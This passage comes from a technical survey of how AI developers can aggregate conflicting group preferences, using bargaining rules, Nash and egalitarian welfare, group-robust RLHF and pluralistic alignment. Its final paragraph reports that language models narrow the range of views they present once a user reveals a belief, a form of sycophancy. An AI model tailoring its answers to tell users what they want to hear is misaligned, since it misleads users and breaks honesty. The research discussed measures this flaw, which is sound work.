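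When the parties share the same beliefs, every Pareto-efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, an approach associated with the economist John Harsanyi. Critch showed that this does not generally hold when beliefs differ. Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20, but if they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

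No robot with fixed weights can match this. It will always favor Alice, always favor Bob, or split the cake, apart from borderline weights, and at least one of them expects 20 or less in every case. Critch's theorem gives the correct rule. At each step, an efficient policy maximizes

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂].

Here Pⱼ(observations) is the probability, under party j's beliefs, of what the system has observed so far given its actions, and Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is the utility party j expects from now on. With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10. The party that predicted better gains influence over the system's goals, as if the two had bet on their predictions.

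In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) later restated the result and suggested applying it to contracts, treaties and joint ventures as well as robots. Both papers assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account.

This kind of efficiency is a doubtful goal for a developer. Alice and Bob each expect to gain, but they can't both be right. The bet always leaves one of them with nothing, and if their utility scales are comparable, it lowers total utility from 40 to 30. A developer who knows the true odds may reasonably prefer to split the cake.

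Critch also notes that efficiency alone doesn't determine which policy the parties should agree on, because a policy that serves only one party can be efficient. Choosing weights may not determine a single policy either. In the three-response example, the weighted sum is highest for A if the majority's weight is above 0.55, and for B if it is between 0.45 and 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every mix of A and B is equally good. No choice of weights singles out the 60/40 Nash policy, which answers A one time in nine. The theorem also leaves out the parties' fallbacks, which Critch lists among the problems for future work.

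### Training objectives as bargainers

Developers can also treat conflicting goals within one model as players in a negotiation. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), in which the players are objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, each with its own reward model. For every objective k, each token the policy generates has an advantage Aₖ, which measures how much better the token is than expected. Ordinary training adds up these advantages with fixed weights wₖ.

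Tan and colleagues argue that this can trap the model at a poor compromise, because reaching a better policy may require one objective to get worse for a while. PLC therefore discounts an objective's loss when the other objectives gain overall. The combined advantage becomes

Σ wₖ · mₖ · Aₖ, with mₖ = 2σ(−Sₖ/τ) if Aₖ is negative and Sₖ is not.

Sₖ is the weighted gain of the other objectives, and mₖ is 1 in all other cases. The multiplier is 1 when the others gain nothing and approaches 0 as their gain grows, at a rate set by τ.

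On a dialogue data set, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, according to the judge model DeepSeek-V3.2. The best competing multi-objective method, GAPO, scored 5.18 and 8.87. The gain on both scores matters because an average can hide a loss to one party, as Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) show in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*. They propose scoring results with a Nash product instead, and penalizing solutions that some party would reject even after a limited concession.

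PLC doesn't use a Nash product, a disagreement point or a veto, and its leniency would be risky if the players were groups of people. The three-response example shows why, with equal weights, no KL penalty and τ = 0.05, the value that gave the best average score in one of the paper's tests. If a policy that always answers B switched to A, the majority would gain 0.45 and the minority would lose 0.55, so ordinary training wouldn't make the switch. PLC gives almost no weight to the minority's loss, so it pushes the policy toward A. It also pushes the policy toward C, because there it gives almost no weight to the majority's loss. Training would move toward an even mix of A and C, which gives each group 0.5 instead of the 0.55 they get from B.

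Tan and colleagues prove that PLC converges to a kind of Pareto consensus, but their proof assumes that these advantages fade as training approaches that consensus, and here they don't. Their experiments also used objectives that a single response can often satisfy together, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about groups with opposed interests.

### Consensus statements and the core

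*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the Nash product to people more directly, to summarize a group's opinions in a statement that treats everyone fairly. A language model prompted with a participant's written opinion stands in for that person, and the participant's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it.

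The method has three steps:

1. List the possible statements as a tree, in which each branch adds a token.
2. Find the probability distribution over complete statements that maximizes the product of everyone's average utility. Participants are the players, so each person has equal weight.
3. Turn the distribution into a rule for writing. At each point, the chance of a token is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to statements continuing with that token.

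Multiplying utilities is sensible here because some of the stand-in models may give low probabilities to every statement. Adding utilities would leave the people those models represent with little influence. The product avoids this because it is scale-invariant: multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive constant doesn't change which statement wins.

The resulting distribution is in the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. This means that no coalition of participants could leave with its share of the probability and make at least one member better off without making any member worse off. A coalition of 40% of the participants that left would decide what happens 40% of the time, but its members would get nothing the rest of the time.

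The proof that the Nash product guarantees this is short. Let uᵢ be participant i's utility under the distribution that maximizes the Nash product, and u′ᵢ the utility under some other distribution. Shifting a little probability toward the other distribution can't raise the product, so the average of u′ᵢ/uᵢ over all participants is at most 1. Suppose a coalition with share s could gain by leaving. Then s · u′ᵢ would be at least uᵢ for every member, so each member's ratio u′ᵢ/uᵢ would be at least 1/s, and higher for at least one member. The coalition's ratios alone would bring the average over all participants above s · (1/s) = 1, which is a contradiction.

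In the three-response example, the minority could leave with 40% of the probability and always answer C, which would give it 0.4, so it would block the utilitarian choice, A. The majority could secure 0.6 on its own, so it would block B, which gives it only 0.55. The core contains the mixes of A and B that give the majority at least 0.6 and the minority at least 0.4. Of these, the 60/40 Nash policy is best for the minority. The core therefore protects large groups as well as small ones, and it excludes the egalitarian answer.

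Blair and Larson tested the guarantee on a small artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps. As the participants' preferences became more polarized, coalitions could improve more and more on a uniform distribution, and by large factors on the utilitarian choice. No coalition could improve on the Nash distribution, as the theorem predicts.

For realistic text, the tree is far too large to list. Blair and Larson suggest building statements from larger chunks, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. An omitted statement may be one that everybody would have much preferred. The guarantee also holds only before the method randomly draws a single statement. Afterward, some participants may find that the chosen statement doesn't reflect their views at all.

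When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson switch to the egalitarian rule and search for text to maximize the probability that the worst-off participant's stand-in model assigns to it. Across three debates, perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) for the worst-off participant averaged 2.87 with their best search method and 6.35 with the best of four ordinary samples. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system that has participants critique and vote on drafts, scored 15.69, though a different language model wrote its statements.

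The comparison favors the search because the search optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Whether people would agree with the result is less certain. In data from 42 people who each rated five statements about abortion, the models' likelihoods correlated positively but fairly weakly with the ratings.

### What happens when language models bargain

A bargaining rule assumes that someone calculates the compromise. When parties negotiate for themselves, a right to refuse protects them from bad deals, but it doesn't ensure that anyone proposes a good one. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this with language models that represented three groups. One model requested a plan, a second chose the only offer, and all three voted. If the vote failed, each group received a fallback payoff. These were the payoffs in one game:

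| Plan | Proposer | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| P2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer offered P2, the requesting group vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. Both P1 and P4 would have been better for all three groups. Among the four plans, the Nash product and egalitarian rules both pick P1. The utilitarian rule picks P2 because it has the highest total, even though the requesting group would lose nine points.

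The main experiment, published in November 2026, used 60 such games and the model Qwen3-Next-80B. All three groups had to approve an offer. They agreed on a plan that helped everyone in only 6 games, although two of the four plans in every game would have done so. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised this to 31 games, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59). The models voted correctly in both conditions, approving all 37 offers that helped everyone and vetoing all 83 that would have hurt a group.

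A smaller study compared voting rules in 12 games with conflicting interests. GPT-4.1 played each game in two versions, for 24 trials per rule. Majority voting passed 15 offers, each of which harmed one group, while unanimity passed only two, both of which helped everyone. Vetoes prevented harm, but the groups also missed many agreements.

The samples are small and the games are artificial, with known payoffs, a single final offer and one model in all three roles. Even 31 agreements in 60 is about what a proposer would get by picking plans at random, if the votes were equally sound. But the result suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a fair compromise just because every group's agent has a veto. A system that computes a compromise and puts it to a vote may work better, though Ali did not test this.

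Training on human negotiations is unlikely to solve the problem, because people often settle for poor deals too. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, found that models trained on such data reproduce this weakness. Steering the outputs toward a higher Nash product raised their scores for closeness to the Nash solution by 20 to 60 percentage points. The steered outputs scored 54% on one set of human negotiations and 89% on another.

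### Who counts as a group

Bargaining rules take the list of groups as given, but changing the list can change the result even when no one's preferences change. With no answer as the fallback, the equal-weight Nash rule picks B for two groups, a majority and a minority. Splitting the majority into two groups with identical preferences gives it two of the three equal weights. The policy then answers A 26% of the time, giving the majority a utility of 0.667 and the minority 0.407.

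Weighting groups by size removes this problem, because splitting a group also splits its weight. It also keeps small groups from having too much influence. Suppose 1% of people value only C, and the rest divide 60/40 between the original majority and minority. The egalitarian rule protects the new group as much as any other. Under that rule, the policy never answers B and answers A and C half the time each, so everyone gets 0.5. Under the size-weighted Nash rule, it answers A 16.5% of the time, B 78% and C 5.5%. The small group then gets 0.055, which a developer may find too little if the issue is vital to its members.

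Weighting groups by size doesn't determine whom to include, such as people who are affected by a model but never use it. These rules also don't determine whether a preference deserves weight. Kıbrıs notes a common criticism of bargaining theory, that two negotiations with the same payoffs get the same solution no matter what they are about. One group's wish to hear a falsehood would count as much as another's wish for a polite tone if the payoffs were the same. The usual answer is to exclude unacceptable responses before the bargaining starts, but then the theory may not cover the most important decisions.

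### Who sets the fallback

Nations considering a joint AI system have a real disagreement point, because they can build separate systems instead. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't stop its release, so the developer decides what counts as their disagreement point. By choosing it, the developer can get nearly any division of the gains while still appearing to follow a neutral rule.

The reference model is a natural candidate for the fallback, because it exists and developers can measure its behavior. Using it also guarantees that training leaves no group worse off. But if the reference model already favors one side, this guarantee mostly preserves the inequality. For example, if it answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the equal-weight Nash policy gives the majority 0.864 and the minority 0.166, barely more than the 0.855 and 0.155 they get under the reference model.

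A developer could instead use refusal as the fallback, which treats the two groups alike in this example. In practice, some groups may lose much more than others when a model doesn't answer. Critch also observes that a group has a reason to exaggerate how good its alternative is when the true alternative is private information. There may be no neutral fallback, but making the choice explicit lets people see and dispute it. Testing several fallbacks, as in the earlier table, shows how much the result depends on that choice.

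### Whether utilities can be compared

Many economists doubt that we can meaningfully compare the size of one person's gain with another's. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, make this objection for AI systems that learn from behavior. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person, so observed behavior can't reveal the scale of their rewards, even though the utilitarian and egalitarian rules depend on it.

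One reply is to use the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which needs no common scale. But neither rule can account for a real difference in how much the groups care. If the minority valued C at 0.01 and B at 0.0055, the equal-weight Nash rule would still pick B, and the majority would give up 0.45 to benefit a minority that hardly cares. NLHF fails in the opposite direction when the majority barely prefers A.

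The Nash rule also depends on attitudes to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country joining the European Union wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both value the tariff rate linearly, the rule sets it at 50% of the maximum. If the country is more averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of the rate, the rule sets it at 33%. The more cautious party gets less, regardless of need or fairness.

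A more radical reply is to use only each party's ranking of the outcomes, but a theorem by Lloyd Shapley limits this approach. With two parties and infinitely many possible agreements, a rule that takes only payoffs as input and uses only their order must either always favor the same party or always choose disagreement.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid this limit by using information about the policies as well as the payoffs. They call the task of combining people's preferred policies into a collective one *policy aggregation*. They measure how highly a person ranks a policy by the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes no better. In the three-response example, the possible policies form a triangle with A, B and C at its corners, and the fraction is a share of the triangle's area. Each group likes always answering B at least as much as 55% of the possible policies. Stretching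 either group's utility scale doesn't change this figure.

With such ranks, several voting rules carry over to policies:

- **Quantile fairness** looks for a policy that ranks as high as possible for the person who ranks it lowest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy is always at least as good as about 37% of all policies for everyone. In the example, the rule picks B.
- **The Borda count** maximizes the average rank. With 60/40 weights, it picks A, whose average rank is 60%, against 55% for B.
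- **The proportional veto core** lets any coalition with x% of the people veto about x% of the policies.

Using ranks therefore doesn't remove the choice between serving the average person and protecting the worst-off one.

Alamdari and colleagues simulated a system that decided which of five warehouses to inspect for five people. Each person cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were on different scales. The Gini index of their payoffs, where 0 means perfect equality, was 0.44 under the utilitarian rule, 0.29 under the egalitarian rule and 0.02 under quantile fairness. They calculated the index after putting everyone's payoffs on a common scale from 0 to 1, so the simulation tested how the rules perform when reward scales differ. They did not include the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which would have been stronger comparisons because, like quantile fairness, they are unaffected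 by scale.

Another weakness of ranking by volume for language models is that the result depends on which responses are listed. If the model can also produce a paraphrase of A, a larger share of the possible policies mostly give A or its paraphrase. Always answering B is then at least as good as only 30% of policies for the majority but 80% for the minority, so quantile fairness shifts toward A. The Nash solution would not change, because a paraphrase adds no new combination of payoffs. A developer who ranks by volume to avoid comparing people's utilities must instead decide which responses count as different.

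## Learning each group's preferences from data

Welfare rules take each group's utilities as given, but a developer usually has only comparisons between responses, and so must estimate how much each group values each response and apply the rule to the estimates. This is risky because the chosen policy will tend to favor responses that the estimates overrate. Zhong and colleagues (2024) work out how to guard against such errors and how much data the procedure needs.

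### From labeled comparisons to one policy

The data consist of n comparisons from each of M groups, and each comparison carries its group's label. The method has four steps:

1. **Give each group its own reward.** A pretrained model turns a prompt and response into a list φ of d numbers, called features. Group m values the response at θₘ · φ + C₀, where θₘ holds the group's d weights and the constant C₀ keeps all rewards positive. The group's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with these rewards.
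2. **Let the groups share structure.** Assume that θₘ = Uαₘ, where the matrix U is the same for every group and αₘ contains only r numbers, with r much smaller than d. For example, groups might differ only in how much they care about detail, humor and caution, so that r = 3. The developer fits U and all the αₘ together, so every group's comparisons help to find U.
3. **Measure the uncertainty.** Around each estimate θ̂ₘ, keep every θ for which √((θ − θ̂ₘ)ᵀΣₘ(θ − θ̂ₘ)) ≤ Γ. The matrix Σₘ records which feature differences group m's comparisons tested. This confidence set is narrow in directions that the group tested often and wide in the others.
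4. **Choose pessimistically.** Score each policy by the lowest welfare that any combination of rewards in the confidence sets would give it, and pick the policy with the highest score.

For the Nash rule with equal weights, step 4 maximizes

min over plausible θ₁, …, θ_M of [V₁(π) · V₂(π) · … · V_M(π)]^(1/M),

where Vₘ(π) is group m's average reward under policy π. The developer can replace the product with the average or the minimum without changing the other steps.

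Suppose the developer estimates that both groups in the three-response example value B at 0.55 and a new compromise, B′, at 0.5. Each estimate is accurate to within 0.05 except the minority's value for B, which might be as low as 0.2 because the minority has rarely compared B with other responses. The lowest plausible product of the two groups' values is 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20 for B′ but 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for B, so the pessimistic policy answers with B′, giving up a little expected value to avoid a response that might be bad for the minority.

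### What the error bound depends on

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C⋆ · √[(r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

The same bound holds for the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules. It compares only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, so it doesn't cover mixtures.

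Halving the error takes the usual fourfold increase in n, the number of comparisons per group. If groups supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest of those numbers.

The middle term comes from learning the shared matrix U and is divided among the M groups. Fitting each group separately would replace the whole sum in the brackets with roughly d. With 1,000 features and r = 3, and ignoring constant factors, sharing gives a smaller bound than separate fitting only when there are more than about 60 groups. With 600 groups, the bound is about a third as large. With two groups, sharing doesn't improve the bound.

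C⋆ measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the responses that the best policy would give, for whichever group is covered worst. A million comparisons between rude and polite answers are little use for learning whether a group prefers long or short ones. Zhong and colleagues also prove that every method's worst-case error is at least a constant times C⋆ · √(r/n), so no method can avoid this dependence on coverage.

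A simulation tested the method with 24 groups, 24 features and r = 3. The groups formed three clusters with different favorite responses, and half of the groups supplied twice as much data as the other half. With at least 150 comparisons per group, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.399 for the shared method and 0.622 for separate fitting. With at least 3,000 comparisons per group, the error was 0.119 for the shared method and 0.225 for separate fitting. The advantage is larger than the bound would suggest for so few groups, though the simulated groups shared exactly the structure that the method assumes.

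Two pooled reward models, including one that weighted every group equally, still had a substantial welfare loss at the largest sample size. So correcting for unequal amounts of data did not make up for the missing labels.

### Cyclic preferences and the return to a constant-sum game

A group whose preferences form a cycle has no utilities to put into a welfare rule. Zhong and colleagues instead work with the comparisons themselves. For each prompt:

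1. For every group and pair of responses, compute the margin, (wins − losses) / comparisons.
2. Average the groups' margins with equal weights to get a matrix N.
3. Subtract an allowance B for uncertainty. Each entry is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the smallest number of times that any group compared the pair.
4. Find the distribution p over responses that maximizes the lowest value of pᵀ(N − B)q over all rival distributions q.

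The result is a pessimistic von Neumann winner. With high probability, no rival beats it by more than ε on average. This ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the number of responses.

This is a constant-sum game because step 2 merges the groups before play begins, so the two players are again rival policies with exactly opposed payoffs. The allowance B makes the game asymmetric, but B shrinks to zero as the data grow. The solution is then the maximal lottery that NLHF without a penalty would find for a population of equally weighted groups.

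The labels therefore affect only how much each group counts. If people in the three-response example answer consistently, the two groups' margins cancel exactly, so the method can't identify B as the compromise any better than it could from evenly split pooled data. It does better if both groups' answers have Bradley–Terry noise, because the winner for two equally weighted groups is then the response with the highest average reward.

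Controlling the weights is still useful. In a second simulation, one of two groups supplied twice as many comparisons as the other. Pooling the raw data produced a response that lost to the correct winner by a margin of 0.021, or about 51% to 49%, however much data there was. The labeled method's error approached zero.

It also becomes harder to guarantee that unpopular responses are rare. If everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner gives each response a probability of one third, even though for each one there is another that everyone prefers. Zhong and colleagues can show that such responses are rare only by assuming that no group's preferences contain cycles, which is the case where the method is least needed.

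### Finding groups that nobody has labeled

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the comparisons. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This doesn't require demographic labels, but the data must show which comparisons came from the same person.

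Then, at each step of policy training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons came from a group that preferred positive movie reviews and 20% from a group that preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict is mild because one review can satisfy both groups.

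The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the human annotators. Each of three data sets, P1 to P3, contained two groups with different preferences. The algorithm had assigned every simulated user to the correct group by its fourth round. The table gives percentage win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4. The second number in each cell is for the group that is the minority in the 10:1 data.

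| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| One reward model, 1:1 data | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

When the data had ten majority examples for every minority example, training on a single reward model left the minority worse off than no training in all three cases. On P1, that reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than random guessing.

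The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF itself is weaker. Its clustering started from an even split of users, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison, and most gains in that row are only 1 to 3 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The annotators were simulated and each followed one of two written instructions, which made them much easier to sort than real people. The developer had also specified the correct number of groups.

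Later work has mostly tried to make this approach more flexible or reduce the computation it needs. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF is unstable to train and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models and further reinforcement learning. MPO instead combines policies already trained for different preferences. Zhong and colleagues point to work by Lee, Sun and Liu (2026) that replaces fixed groups with preferences that vary with each user's context.

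### Training on the group with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use labeled groups but skip the reward models. For each group g, they calculate the DPO loss L_g(π), which measures how badly the policy predicts that group's choices. Training solves

min over π of [ max over w of Σ w_g · L_g(π) ],

where the weights w are nonnegative and sum to 1. This is another two-player zero-sum game, but here the policy plays against the group weights instead of a rival policy. The groups therefore stay separate inside a constant-sum game.

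Each training step draws a comparison from some group, raises that group's weight by an amount that depends on the loss, and then updates the policy on the comparison, scaled by the new weight. A correction for group size keeps groups with little data from falling behind. If training changes only the model's last layer, the average of the parameters over T steps has an error proportional to 1/√T. The averaged parameters form a single model that a developer can deploy, unlike an average of whole policies.

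Ramesh and colleagues tested a version based on IPO with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on GlobalOpinionQA survey questions from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Over five runs, the method achieved lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-performing country, and it narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries that started out worst were apparently Egypt and Japan, going by the order of the list. Japan had the most data, so a lack of data doesn't explain its poor result. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the problem to the base model.

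Two features of this design limit what it can show about shared policies. First, the prompt names the group, so the model can learn to answer each country differently instead of finding a compromise. Second, a group can have a high loss without having low welfare. If a group splits 50–50 on every comparison, its DPO loss can't fall below 0.69, whereas a group that splits 90–10 can reach 0.33. Training may keep adding weight to the evenly split group even though no policy could predict its choices any better.

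Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. Cai and colleagues list newer group-robust methods from 2026 and caution that the results of all such welfare methods depend strongly on the choice of welfare function.

### Making nonlinear rules cheaper

A developer who has trained one policy for each of several objectives can optimize a weighted average of those objectives without further training. The best policy for the average is proportional to π₁^α₁ · π₂^α₂ · …, where the α's are the weights, so the developer can combine the policies while generating text. Nash and egalitarian rules have no such formula, and changing the rule normally requires retraining.

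*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) avoids optimizing a nonlinear rule directly by turning it into a series of weighted averages. The developer defines a target set of all the payoff combinations that are good enough under the rule. Each round, the method finds the point in this set nearest to the average payoffs so far. The direction toward that point gives the weights for the next round.

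In the three-response example, let the target be at least 0.55 for both groups, and start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

1. The weighted average favors A, with payoffs (1, 0). The nearest target point is (1, 0.55), so all the weight moves to the minority.
2. The best response is now C. The average payoffs become (0.5, 0.5), the nearest target point is (0.55, 0.55), and the weights become equal.
3. With equal weights, the best response is B. It remains the best in every later round, so the average approaches (0.55, 0.55).

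The method also handles groups that share objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but weigh them differently. It gives each group its own target set and trains the policy either to reach the region where all the sets overlap or to minimize a combined measure of its distances from them. The error for the overlap goal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(comparisons) and 1/√(rounds), and it depends on the objective with the poorest data coverage.

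When no policy meets every group's target, the choice of targets can strongly affect the outcome. If the majority demands 0.9 and the minority 0.5, the nearest feasible policy answers A about 37% of the time and B otherwise. The majority then gets 0.71 and the minority 0.35, so the group with the higher target does better.

Xiong and Singh tested a practical version on Llama-2-7B, using separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. It ran for seven rounds and needed almost no training beyond the initial policies. The table shows the distance from the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, where lower is better:

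| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Projection | Averaged parameters | Combined policies | Trained on nonlinear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.971 | 0.808 | 0.555 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 1.314 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.153 | 1.137 | 1.526 |

For harmlessness and humor, the projection method's advantage over combining policies nearly disappears at some weights (0.720 against 0.723 at equal weights). The measure also favors the projection method, which minimizes this distance directly, while two of the methods compared with it optimize a weighted average. Each test used a single set of weights, so the results show that the method can follow a nonlinear rule efficiently, but they don't show how well it reconciles groups.

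### Disagreement inside a group

Pooling still happens within each group, so a group looks indifferent to a response that half its members love and half hate. A welfare rule may then treat the response as harmless to the group. The GlobalOpinionQA experiment hides even more disagreement within groups, because it counts each country's most popular answer as the winner whether 95% or 40% of people chose it.

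Finer groups would reduce this problem but leave less data for each. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, doubling the number of groups halves n. In the bound of Zhong and colleagues, the term for learning the shared matrix U stays the same, and only the smaller terms grow. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, the number of features, so it may not apply to very small groups or single people, even though the bound seems to favor them. Language models often use thousands of features, and few annotators will make that many comparisons.

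Someone also has to choose the group labels. Zhong and colleagues take the list of groups and their weights as given, and assume that membership is known and preferences don't change. They leave open how to handle uncertain membership or people who belong to several groups. They also assume that people report their preferences honestly, although a group might gain by misreporting them.

### Groups with little data

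Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) show in *MixDPO* how average scores can hide poor results for small groups. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured how strongly it favored the responses people had chosen. On two data sets built to capture diverse values, education groups with few comparisons tended to have below-average results. These groups had little effect on the average over all comparisons, so it barely reflected their poor results.

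Pessimism can instead favor the group whose values are less certain. Suppose the developer knows the majority's values in the three-response example exactly but the minority's only to within 0.3. The egalitarian rule uses the lowest plausible values, so the minority looks worse off than it is. If the policy may mix responses, it answers C 30% of the time and B otherwise. The majority's payoff drops from 0.55 to 0.385, while the minority's true payoff rises to 0.685. Collecting more data from the minority would therefore benefit the majority.

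### Scales that comparisons do not fix

Even unlimited comparisons can't determine the zero point or scale of a group's utilities. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. The scale is unknown because people who care more and people who answer more consistently produce the same pattern of choices. If the minority merely answers more consistently than the majority, its estimated rewards will be larger, and the utilitarian rule may switch from A to C.

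MixDPO lets the strength of preferences vary across comparisons. On one of two data sets, PRISM, it improved the average result across groups without using group labels. But it learns a single distribution of strengths for the whole population, so a developer can't use it to find out which group cares more.

The zero point matters even for the Nash rule, which is supposed to avoid comparisons between groups. If the majority is treated as three equally weighted groups and the minority as two, and the policy must give one fixed response, the Nash rule picks B when the constant C₀ is 1 and A when it is 3. A large constant makes the product behave like an average, just as a very bad fallback would in bargaining. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies, and their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen in advance. Xiong and Singh fix the zero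 point by assuming that a known baseline policy has the same score on every objective, which also can't be checked against the data.

The Nash bargaining rule avoids both problems if the developer measures each group's gain over a specific fallback policy. Subtracting the fallback's value cancels the unknown constant, and rescaling a group's utilities doesn't change which policy the rule selects. The subtraction also removes the constant from the egalitarian rule, but that rule still needs a common scale across groups.

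## Giving different groups different answers

All the rules and training methods in the last two sections can produce one policy for everyone. A chatbot can often do better, because it answers people one at a time and may know something about who is asking. In the three-response example, it could give A to majority members and C to minority members. Everyone would then get a value of 1, compared with an average of 0.6 under the best shared policy. All the bargaining and welfare rules would pick these separate answers, because neither group can do any better.

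This solution requires information about which group a user belongs to, and it assumes that people care only about the answers they receive. If either condition fails, a model may still be able to reflect disagreement in another way.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

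- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers from whatever perspective it is asked to take, such as that of a culture or a school of thought.
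- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

In the three-response example, if people answer with their favorites, these would produce:

| Form | Output | Value to majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that describes A, B and C | Depends on how people value an overview |
| Steerable | A from the majority's perspective, C from the minority's | 1, 1 |
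| Distributional | A 60% of the time, C 40% of the time | 0.6, 0.4 |

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before running it. It is less suitable for serving users, because a minority member would get A 60% of the time. Both groups would also do better under a policy that mostly answered B, as in the mixture game.

Each form requires the developer to make a difficult choice. An Overton-pluralistic model can create false balance if its developer counts too many views as reasonable, although reporting how much support each view has could reduce this risk. A steerable model may reduce a group to a stereotype, and the developer must decide which perspectives to allow. For distributional pluralism, the developer must choose which population to match, and nobody has data on how often people would give each answer to most open-ended questions.

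The choice of population matters because a model can match the overall distribution of answers and still misrepresent the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong about both groups but still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly.

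### How well current models do

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured Overton pluralism by surveying 1,208 people in the United States on 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well the responses of eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

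The models covered 35–41% of the viewpoints on average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 17%, and the combined responses of all eight models would score 69%. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raised the average to 48%, but seven of the eight models still scored below the 52% that a model would get by covering only the most common viewpoint on each question. This may be partly because people who share a view don't always agree on whether a response represents it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

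Political neutrality is a different goal from covering many viewpoints. Seven of the models also had neutrality ratings from an earlier study, and those that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but one would be plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views.

Coverage also depends on what information the model has about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with claims from real online discussions and finds that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. So the information a model uses to personalize its answers can also narrow the range of views a user sees.

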